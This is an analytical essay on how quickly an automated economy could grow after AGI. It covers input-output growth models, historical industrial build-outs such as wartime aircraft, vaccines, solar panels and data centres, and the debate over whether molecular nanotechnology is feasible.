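*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a shorter payback time. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour would do about $263,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. At $200,000, nearer to what Binder thinks capable humanoids cost today, the robot would pay for itself in nine months. Both figures assume the robot can do the whole job, which no current humanoid can.

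A short payback time shows that companies would want to buy robots, but not how quickly anyone could make them. The payback time also depends on human wages. If robots became so common that an hour of manual work was worth $3, the $30,000 robot would need more than a year to pay for itself.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They guess, based on experience curves in other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If each doubling took a year at first, and the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. The total time would stay below six years, however many doublings there were.

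The growth of a fully automated industry would obviously have some limit. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that its doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But a rat eats food that other organisms have made, while an automated industry would have to make its own steel, chips and electricity.

### How Binder calculates the growth rate

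Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes the suppliers that Davidson and Hadshar's first method leaves out. He combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with government statistics on how much plant and equipment each industry owns. Together, these data show how much steel, electricity and machinery the economy needs to make more of each.

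The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. Suppose every industry grows at the same rate, g, and nobody consumes anything. Each industry's output then has two uses, supplying current production and adding to the stock of equipment:

x = Ax + gBx

Here x is a list of each industry's annual output. A is a table of the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, and B is a table of the equipment it needs per unit of annual output. Rearranging gives:

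(I − A)^(-1)Bx = (1/g)x

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The equation means that multiplying x by the matrix (I − A)^(-1)B changes the size of x but not its proportions. The factor by which the size changes is called an eigenvalue, and g is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

An invented economy with only two industries shows how this works:

| To produce one unit a year | Machines used up | Energy used up | Machines installed |
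|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

With the rows and columns in the order machines, energy:

A = [0.2, 0.1; 0.2, 0.1]

B = [1, 1.5; 0, 0]

(I − A)^(-1)B = [1.29, 1.93; 0.29, 0.43]

The largest eigenvalue is 1.71, so the growth rate g is 1/1.71, or 0.58 a year. The doubling time is ln(2)/g, or 1.2 years.

The economy grows fastest when it produces 4.5 units of machines for every unit of energy. Suppose it makes 45 units of machines and 10 of energy a year. Production uses up 10 units of machines and all the energy, which leaves 35 units of machines to install. Making one unit of machines a year requires 1 unit of installed machines, and making one unit of energy requires 1.5, so the existing stock is 45 × 1 + 10 × 1.5, or 60 units. The stock therefore grows by 35/60, or about 58%, a year.

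Binder's full model also subtracts the equipment that wears out each year, adds robots for physical work and computing for all work, and allows for the delay between paying for a factory and using it. In the two-industry example, a one-year delay for every machine would cut g from 0.58 to 0.39 and lengthen the doubling time to 1.8 years.

### Binder's results

This table converts the growth rates in the first part of Binder's series into doubling times. Each row includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

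| Assumption added | Doubling time in years, with plants run as they are now | Doubling time in years, with plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour replaced at no cost | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining costs more and industry replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Factories and equipment take time to deliver | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

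The result holds beyond the American economy. In a rougher calculation for 18 rich countries, Binder found doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years for all except two with unreliable data.

A fully automated economy could grow much faster than today's because it would reinvest far more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them. If industry could manufacture its own workers, it could put nearly all its output into growth.

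Binder's essay understates how much the cost of robots and computing matters. Binder claims that a tenfold increase in this cost "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but in his own series it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants are run as they are now. Growth would still be very fast, but industry would expand about 30-fold over a decade instead of more than 300-fold.

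Construction delays make less difference than an engineer might expect. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. This is optimistic, since most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. But even with waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would double in 1.5 years if plants ran day and night. The plants in the RAND study took an average of 31 months to build and start up. Their owners spent the money gradually during construction, so the average dollar was spent about 19 months before the plant was running. That delay is within the range Binder tested.

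### Do robot-run plants count as proven?

Binder assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, with robots and computers doing the workers' jobs. Much of the evidence from pioneer plants therefore doesn't apply to his model, because those plants' troubles came mostly from new process steps. His data also reflect what companies spent and produced, so they already include ordinary overruns and breakdowns. A plant that exceeds its budget would slow growth in this model only if it cost more per unit of output than plants did in 2017.

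Whether a robot-run plant counts as proven depends on how much the robots change. If humanoid robots took over every job in an existing steel mill, the furnaces and the heat and mass balance would stay the same. But the robots would have to clear blockages, repair pumps and notice unusual smells. People do this work in every plant, and much of it depends on process knowledge. A mill without people would therefore be a pioneer plant in its operation and maintenance, even if its chemistry were a century old.

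The owner of a running mill could reduce the risk by replacing one job at a time and keeping experienced staff until the robots had proved reliable. Other mills could then copy the equipment and the robots' skills. The first automated plants might therefore disappoint, but later ones should do better.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that industry could double in four to eight months if it designed plants for robots from the start and adapted its methods to cheap robot labour. It would do without offices and driver's cabs, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bring back methods from as early as 1947 that used more labour and less machinery. Companies have used many of these methods before, but never in this combination or with robots, so this faster estimate has less support from proven practice.

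Suppose every new plant in the two-industry economy cost twice its estimate and ran at half its design capacity. Each unit of output would need four times as much capital, so the growth rate g would fall from 0.58 to 0.15 and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 4.8 years. This is an illustration with invented figures, not a forecast.

Wear makes the slowdown worse. If 10% of the machines wore out each year, the original economy would double in 1.4 years, but the disappointing one would take 15 years because it would use most of its surplus to replace machines. A fast-growing economy can absorb a moderate rise in costs, but a large enough rise would almost stop its growth.

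Plants probably would not all keep falling short like this, since the RAND plants with no new process steps came close to their design capacity. In the example without wear, if only the first doubling went badly, three doublings would take about seven years instead of three and a half. That delay would matter a lot to a forecast of transformation within two or three years, but much less to a forecast for 2050.

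### Why the first doubling takes longest

Yearly doubling assumes an economy already organised for growth, which today's isn't. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States now, and construction almost 20%, compared with 5%. That shift would be hard because retailers and hospitals can't easily be converted to make machine tools.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take. Binder starts with a simple model in which investors divert part of the economy's output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13% of US output each year, roughly what the country now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years because the automated sector grows exponentially.

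In a more detailed model of 71 industries, an imaginary planner directs investment to wherever it will increase growth most, without letting people's consumption fall. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts low. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Binder uses utility output as a measure of the whole economy's size. With realistic delays and plants running day and night, he expects that output to double in four or five years and then again in little more than two. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

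The model's timeline starts only when AI and robots can do all the necessary work. Binder concedes that it assumes "a mature automated economy from the start", and that early construction could be slower while robots learn to build. Real investors would also make mistakes that the model's planner doesn't. But companies might build many robots and factories before full automation arrived, which would shorten the transition.

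### Slow adoption and regulation

Binder accepts that companies might take years to adopt the new technology, but argues that this would only delay an industrial explosion. He calls a delay of a few years "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The simple investment model supports him, since even a tiny automated sector soon outgrows the rest of the economy. But a few years matter to people who need time to prepare, and to anyone who predicts that the world will change within months of AI overtaking people.

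He argues that stopping the explosion through regulation would take worldwide agreement. If one country banned the robots, another could build them and become vastly richer and better armed. This is a good argument that a single country's ban would fail, but it is less convincing about controls on supplies that few countries can make. Restrictions on ASML's chip-printing machines, for example, could slow a rival's automation for years.

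Regulation could also slow construction without stopping it. Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that AI eliminates "regulatory time entirely", which would require governments to drop their planning and safety checks or greatly speed them up. Competition between countries might push them to do so, but a calculation from input-output tables can't show whether it would.

Some readers of Binder's series asked who would buy so much output. Much of it would be machinery for further growth rather than consumer goods, so an industrial explosion wouldn't require people to buy a new car every week. But someone would still have to want the growth. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output to keep up with competitors. Vasco Grilo reposted an interview with Binder, Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and commented that the analyses show an industrial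 explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

### Raw materials, energy and chips

Declining ore quality would slow growth only slightly. Copper miners now dig ore that contains about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900, and faster growth would force them to use even poorer deposits. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc could need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron about 1.5 times as much. This would reduce the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical equipment, though the motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier.

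Oil is a more serious problem. Binder estimates that the world has already extracted about half of all recoverable oil. Doubling the world's capital stock would bring that to 70 or 80%, and there isn't enough left to build an economy five times today's size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Industry would therefore have to switch to electricity. At the equipment costs projected for 2030, Binder calculates doubling times of about 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries, compared with 0.9 years with fossil fuels. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which a reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* called far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed. The nuclear figure depends on projected costs, and nuclear plants have some of the worst overruns of any energy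 project.

Another reader asked whether the world could double its production of the most advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the capital the economy needs, so the economy could build more chip factories to make up for their long construction times. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry.

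Input-output tables can hide bottlenecks because they treat each industry's output as a single product. A machine that prints advanced chips is counted much like any other machinery of the same price. But if only one factory can make an essential lens, spending more on machinery in general won't produce more lenses. Such hidden bottlenecks are probably a greater threat to yearly doubling than a shortage of iron or copper.

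### Weak links

Economists have another reason to expect slower growth. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 began with the failure of a rubber seal, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Production can likewise depend on its weakest link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model in which tasks are complements, like hardware and software in the model by Growiec and colleagues. If AI performed some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

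(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of total costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. They assume that tasks a person could do on a computer make up a third of the economy. Automating them all perfectly would then raise output by only 19% (the paper gives 18%).

Part of the reason is that the model holds everything else constant. If all the displaced office workers moved into physical jobs and doubled the labour available there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%, and the fixed stock of machines would then be the main limit. The 19% figure doesn't apply to Binder's economy, because robots do the physical work there as well and the machines multiply.

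Binder argues that production could keep growing even if some tasks resisted automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers displaced from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, by which time he thinks AI would probably have learned the last tasks. The argument works well if almost anyone can do the remaining work, but badly if it requires rare skills, such as getting a new chip factory to run properly, which a displaced accountant might need years to learn.

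Many of the tasks that economists say may be hard to automate have little to do with industry. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might need people for decades include caring for a confused elderly patient, running a kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last resembles the work needed to build more factories. An economy could double its steel output every year without automating childcare.

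Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines gradually take over more tasks. If automation continues as it has since 1950, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raises the second figure to 13%. In both scenarios, growth eventually explodes if machines can do every task. If people always have to do a few tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

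The historical evidence behind these forecasts is fragile. To estimate how quickly past automation spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". They calculate from its answers that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across the private economy. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

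Past automation may also be a poor guide to general-purpose robots. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that human weak links will stop mattering once robots can do physical work as well as a typical person. The author expects this around 2030 and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. That date is a guess based largely on how quickly AI has improved at tasks done on a computer, and there is much less evidence from physical work.

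Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, while Jones and Tonetti measure income, which depends on prices. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. As computing became abundant, each additional unit became worth less. An automated economy could likewise produce a thousand times as much machinery without making people a thousand times richer. In a war, however, the number of drones and shells matters more than their price.

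Binder agrees with Jones and Tonetti that full automation could lead to explosive growth, and disagrees mainly about how soon it will happen. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring forward its dangers, because someone who damages a single link, such as the financial system, can do enormous harm. He therefore doesn't see the slower timetable as a reason to worry less about AI.

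## How fast has industry grown when speed mattered most?

Binder and others calculate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. Several real industries have grown faster than that for a few years, during a war, a pandemic or a rush of investment. If output grows from A to B over a time T, its average doubling time is:

T × ln(2)/ln(B/A)

| What grew | From | To | Doubling time in months |
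|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft by weight, 1940 to 1944 | 24.6 million pounds a year | 1,101 million pounds a year | 9 |
| Bombers from Ford's Willow Run plant, January 1943 to August 1944 | 37 a month | 428 a month | 5 |
| US merchant ships by carrying capacity, 1941 to 1943 | 1.1 million tons a year | 19 million tons a year | 6 |
| Covid-19 vaccinations worldwide, February to June 2021 | 4 million doses a day | 40 million doses a day | 1.5 |
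| Chinese solar cells, 2005 to 2010 | 0.13 gigawatts a year | 11 gigawatts a year | 9 |
| Chinese solar panels, 2020 to 2023 | 125 gigawatts a year | 499 gigawatts a year | 18 |
| Specialised AI data centres, 18 months to early 2026 | 1 (relative capacity) | more than 3 | under 12 |
| Humanoid robots, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 4,700 in six months | 25,000 in six months | 5 |
| For comparison: the whole US economy, 1940 to 1944 | 1 (relative output) | about 1.8 | 58 |

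The last row is a reason for caution about applying these growth rates to a whole economy. Aircraft output doubled every nine months, but the American economy took almost five years to double at its wartime rate. Like chipmakers in recent decades, the fast-growing industries drew workers, materials and machines from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do. Most of these industries also started very small.

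### American aircraft

In 1939 American factories made 921 warplanes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. In 1944 they made 96,318, and the planes were much larger. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, estimates that between 1940 and 1944 the industry's floor space grew about 12-fold, its workforce about 16-fold, and its output by weight 45-fold. Output per worker therefore almost tripled.

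Engineers already knew how to build good aircraft, and carmakers knew how to run assembly lines, but hardly anyone had combined the two. Before the war an order for 50 planes was large, and skilled mechanics adjusted the parts of each one by hand. Manufacturers asked the government to freeze its designs so that they could set up moving lines, but this was impossible because crews in the desert, the Arctic and the Pacific needed different equipment. So the army let factories build a standard model and had the finished planes altered elsewhere. It opened 28 modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak.

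Managers and engineers were scarcer than factory workers. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. One study cited in the official history concluded that the time companies needed to build up their management was among the main limits on the whole expansion. AI managers that companies could copy would ease this shortage, provided the original had learned the job.

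Ford's Willow Run plant, near Detroit, had one of the slowest starts. Ford broke ground in spring 1941 to make the B-24, a bomber that had first flown in 1939 and was already in production in San Diego. Ford planned to finish one an hour, but Willow Run completed only 56 in 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. According to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, each change to the bomber required slow, expensive changes to the assembly line, and critics nicknamed the plant "Will it Run". Ford also struggled to adapt its car-making methods and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected.

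By March 1944 Ford was finishing a bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. In August it made 428, equal by weight to half of the German aircraft industry's output in its best month (History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*). Ford, which was using an unproven method to build a proven bomber, had needed about 21 months to get from bare ground to 37 bombers a month, and another 19 months to increase that almost twelvefold.

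A new bomber took even longer. The army ordered prototypes of the B-29 in 1940, the first one flew in September 1942, and the plane did not enter combat until June 1944. It still had so many faults that, according to the official history, it was effectively service-tested in combat. The P-80, a jet fighter whose prototype Lockheed built in 143 days, first flew in January 1944, but only four had reached Europe when the war there ended.

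### Liberty ships

Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* traces the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel, to plans that British shipbuilders took to the United States in September 1940. The designers accepted a slow ship with an old-fashioned steam engine so that production wouldn't depend on turbines and gears, which were in limited supply and which the navy needed for warships.

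The first Liberty ships from each yard took more than six months from keel laying to delivery. By late 1943 the yards needed 30 days, and output per worker had risen by about 40% a year, according to course material from the University of Houston. One California yard launched a ship less than five days after laying its keel (SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*), but this was a publicity feat, and workers had assembled large sections in advance.

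Economists often use the Liberty ships as a textbook case of workers learning through practice. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that much of the improvement coincided with extra equipment and lower quality. He measured quality by the risk of fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Three Liberty ships broke in two. A wartime government could reasonably accept that risk to get more ships, but part of the apparent productivity gain came from making a worse product.

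The supply of materials also limited production. In July 1942 the government cancelled an order for 200 ships from a new yard in New Orleans, citing a steel shortage. More shipbuilders, whether people or robots, would not have increased the supply of steel.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The vaccine made by the American company Moderna shows how little of a project's time can go into design:

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
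|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's genetic sequence | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| Making a first batch and preparing the first human trial | 13 January to 16 March 2020 | 9 weeks |
| Human trials and US authorisation | 16 March to 18 December 2020 | 9 months |
| Reaching 1 billion doses given worldwide, of all vaccines | December 2020 to April 2021 | about 4.5 months |
| Reaching 9 billion | April to December 2021 | about 8 months |

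An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and its organisers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus naturally. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have given an answer sooner, but not doing so was an ethical choice, and faster thinking would not have removed the resulting delay.

Vaccine manufacturing grew quickly partly because governments paid companies to prepare factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and partly because the vaccines needed very little mRNA. A dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine contains 30 micrograms, so the 3 billion doses the two companies made in 2021 needed only about 90 kilograms. The vaccine row in the table is therefore a poor guide to industries that have to move millions of tonnes.

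Known methods and experience mattered too. By October 2021 two Chinese companies, Sinovac and Sinopharm, had supplied almost half of all doses by growing the virus and killing it, a technique that vaccine makers had used for decades. The American company Novavax, which had never brought a vaccine to market, planned to make 2 billion doses in 2021. It struggled to prove that its factories were all making the same product, and it delivered hardly any doses that year. Pfizer had far more experience, but problems with raw materials still made it halve its 2020 target from 100 million doses to 50 million.

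### Chinese solar panels

Bell Labs demonstrated the silicon solar cell in 1954, half a century before Chinese production took off. Chinese companies bought complete production lines from Western suppliers and hired scientists who had trained abroad, so they began with a working product and a working process.

Solar panel makers' main obstacle was purified silicon. Its price rose from about $30 a kilogram in 2003 to more than $400 in 2008, because the chemical plants that make it took years to build, while panel factories could expand much sooner. More recently the limit has been demand. By 2024 the world's factories could make roughly twice as many panels as customers were installing, and the largest Chinese manufacturers were losing money. The slower doubling after 2020 therefore isn't evidence of a technical limit.

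Researchers reported the first solar cell made with perovskites, a newer family of solar materials, in 2009. The British company Oxford PV made its first commercial delivery of panels that combine perovskite with silicon 15 years later, in September 2024. Over the same period, China's annual output of ordinary panels grew more than a hundredfold.

### AI data centres

The AI industry has built some of its own facilities fast. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It used an empty factory and brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full connection to the grid. Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the first data centres to use a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, would take one to 3.6 years to reach that size after construction began.

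Satellite images show that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. But the equipment these sites need is in short supply. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives these waits:

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
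|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Connection to the grid | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| A new factory for memory chips | About 2 years |

Memory is a particularly tight constraint. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' inventories fell from almost four months' supply to three weeks'. Analysts cited by the IEA calculate that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. In 2025 the industry also ran short of capacity for packaging, the final stage of chipmaking, which encloses the chip and provides it with power and cooling.

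Data centres could still triple in capacity because they used less than 2% of the world's electricity. Their owners could outbid other customers for equipment, or generate their own power as xAI did. Such growth gets harder as the industry becomes larger. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so a company that generates its own power may have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection.

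In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 in 2025, so their use would double in nearly five years. AI data centres' electricity use is growing faster, but the IEA expects that growth to slow. Their use rose by 50% in 2025, while the agency's spring projection of a tripling by 2030 works out at about 25% a year.

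*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that developers plan 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and that the power grid is the main bottleneck, ahead of chips. The same IEA outlook also lists shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

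Some of the wait for grid connections is due more to rules than to construction. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including wind and solar farms and data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. A determined government could therefore shorten this part of the wait without building much.

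### Chip factories in Taiwan and Arizona

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its Fab 18 in Taiwan in January 2018 and started mass production there in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. Its first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the last quarter of 2024, although it used a process that was already running in Taiwan.

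TSMC blamed the delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. It also had to deal with unfamiliar suppliers and American building rules. Once the factory opened, the share of its chips that worked soon matched or slightly exceeded that of comparable Taiwanese plants, according to the company. TSMC had reproduced its manufacturing process, but had more trouble reproducing the workforce and suppliers it had in Taiwan. AI instructors or robots might have saved much of the extra year, but they would have saved less of the two years that TSMC needed even in Taiwan with experienced crews.

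### Humanoid robots

Estimates of humanoid robot output in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. The head of another industry body put China's figure above 40,000, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives the market research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The table uses IDC's count.

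These companies started with an established supply chain, because makers of electric cars and drones already bought motors, batteries and sensors in huge quantities. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes China's dominance to cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and heavy state backing.

Prices of humanoid robots have fallen quickly. Unitree, one of the two largest manufacturers, reported in its share prospectus that its average price fell from about 593,000 yuan ($83,000) in 2023 to 168,000 yuan ($23,500) in the first nine months of 2025. Much of the drop came from selling smaller models. By August 2026 the company had built around 18,000 humanoids (Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026).

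Far fewer robots do paid work. Research and education brought in almost three-quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in those nine months of 2025, and industrial customers brought in less than a tenth. UBTech, a Chinese company that sells to factories, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. Many of the robots now in Chinese factories are on trial lines.

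Humanoid robots have sold faster than forecasters expected but have done less useful work. The bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). In January 2025, Elon Musk said that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year and that he expected several thousand to be doing useful work by the end of it. A year later, he told investors that Optimus was still in development and was not doing any significant work in Tesla's factories.

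If manufacturers started from today's rate of about 50,000 capable robots a year and doubled output annually, they would need about ten years to make 100 million. That is the fast end of Lee's forecast. If output doubled every five months, they would need about five years, but none of the industries in the table kept up that pace for five years once it had become large.

### Proven designs and new ones

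Once a factory or shipyard could make a working product, output usually doubled within a year. The wait before that point varied far more, from 21 months at Willow Run to nearly four years for the B-29 and 15 years for perovskite panels. Doubling times exclude this wait, so a forecast that applies them from the day a technology is invented will predict growth that is too fast. The table also contains only successes. Including Novavax, which had money, urgency and a vaccine that worked, would have made the record look worse.

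The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best evidence that industry can also build new technology quickly. In autumn 1943 the chemical company DuPont began building a reactor at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. Its designers planned for 250 times the power of the test reactor in Tennessee, which had not yet started up. The Hanford reactor started in September 1944, less than a year later, but soon shut down because the reaction produced a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. Nobody had predicted this problem at that scale. But DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and loading these with fuel solved the problem. The reactor was producing plutonium at full power by February 1945.

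This was a pioneer plant, and a generous safety margin protected it from an unforeseen danger. The project also had almost unlimited money, many of the world's best physicists and a government that paid for several rival methods at once. Moderna developed its vaccine quickly for similar reasons, and because it could build on decades of earlier work on mRNA. Proven designs are the safer basis for rapid growth, but a new design can grow almost as fast if its scientific foundations exist and a funder accepts that some of the money will be wasted.

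All these build-outs relied on human labour, and automation could make growth faster or slower. Robots could work through the night and share skills that wartime factories had to teach each recruit. But the United States had about 8 million unemployed people available to train in 1940, whereas an automated industry would first have to build its robots. Robots also would not have produced the steel that the New Orleans shipyard lacked, unless they had already built more steelworks.

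## Could an AI quickly build molecular nanotechnology?

Molecular nanotechnology has much weaker scientific foundations than the first atomic bombs or Moderna's vaccine had. It is a good test of the engineering objection because the fastest catastrophe scenarios, such as Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria, have relied on it.

### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which describes tiny "assemblers" that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. His more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), instead proposes factories that might fit on a desk. Microscopic conveyors would carry small molecules to moving arms. Each arm would press its molecule against a chosen spot on the product until the two bonded, and larger arms would join the finished parts into bigger ones. Drexler calls the bonding step mechanosynthesis.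 The machine would control where each reaction happened, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), Drexler claimed that each device would perform more than a million operations a second and that a factory could make a 1-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each device placed a million atoms a second, assembling that many in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 million billion devices working in parallel.

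The factories could also double in number in under three hours. Starting from one kilogram, 40 doublings would produce about a billion tonnes of factories in less than five days, if energy, waste heat and raw materials didn't slow them down. Binder's automated economy would need about 40 years for 40 doublings. If Drexler's figures were achievable, most of the evidence about how slowly factories expand would stop mattering once the first nanofactory worked.

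Yudkowsky's microbes resemble the free-roaming assemblers Drexler described in 1986 more than the factory he described in 1992. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler considers his analysis of the assemblers more uncertain than his analysis of the factory. The catastrophe scenario therefore depends on the version with less technical support.

The word "diamondoid" has two meanings. Chemists use it for a family of molecules whose carbon atoms form cages like those in diamond. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology use it for almost any material with strength and stiffness similar to diamond's, including carbon nanotubes and sapphire. "Diamondoid bacteria" isn't a scientific term. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) traced it to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky.

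Cells are full of molecular machines too, but they work very differently from Drexler's:

| | Machines in cells | Drexler's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Soft, flexible molecules | Stiff parts, like gears and arms |
| Transport | Mostly random drift through water | Conveyors and fixed channels |
| Random jostling from heat | Helps the machine work | Causes errors |
| Surroundings | Warm water | A vacuum or a sealed housing |

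### The dispute over whether it could work

Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued against the proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001. He said the arms would be too bulky to control every atom in a reaction ("fat fingers") and that atoms would stick to them ("sticky fingers"). *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the exchange that followed. Drexler replied that his arms would position whole molecules, whose atoms already hold one another in place, and that enzymes carry out reactions without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water and so can't make steel or silicon crystals. He thought that without something like an enzyme, pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

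In *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008), the physicist Richard Jones accepted that cells prove complex assembly is possible at this scale, but he objected to the gears and expected advanced nanotechnology to imitate the soft machinery of cells. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had worked on Drexler-style designs for years, replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that many of the difficulties were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers." They argued that sealed housings would protect the gears and that diamond motors wouldn't need random jostling to run.

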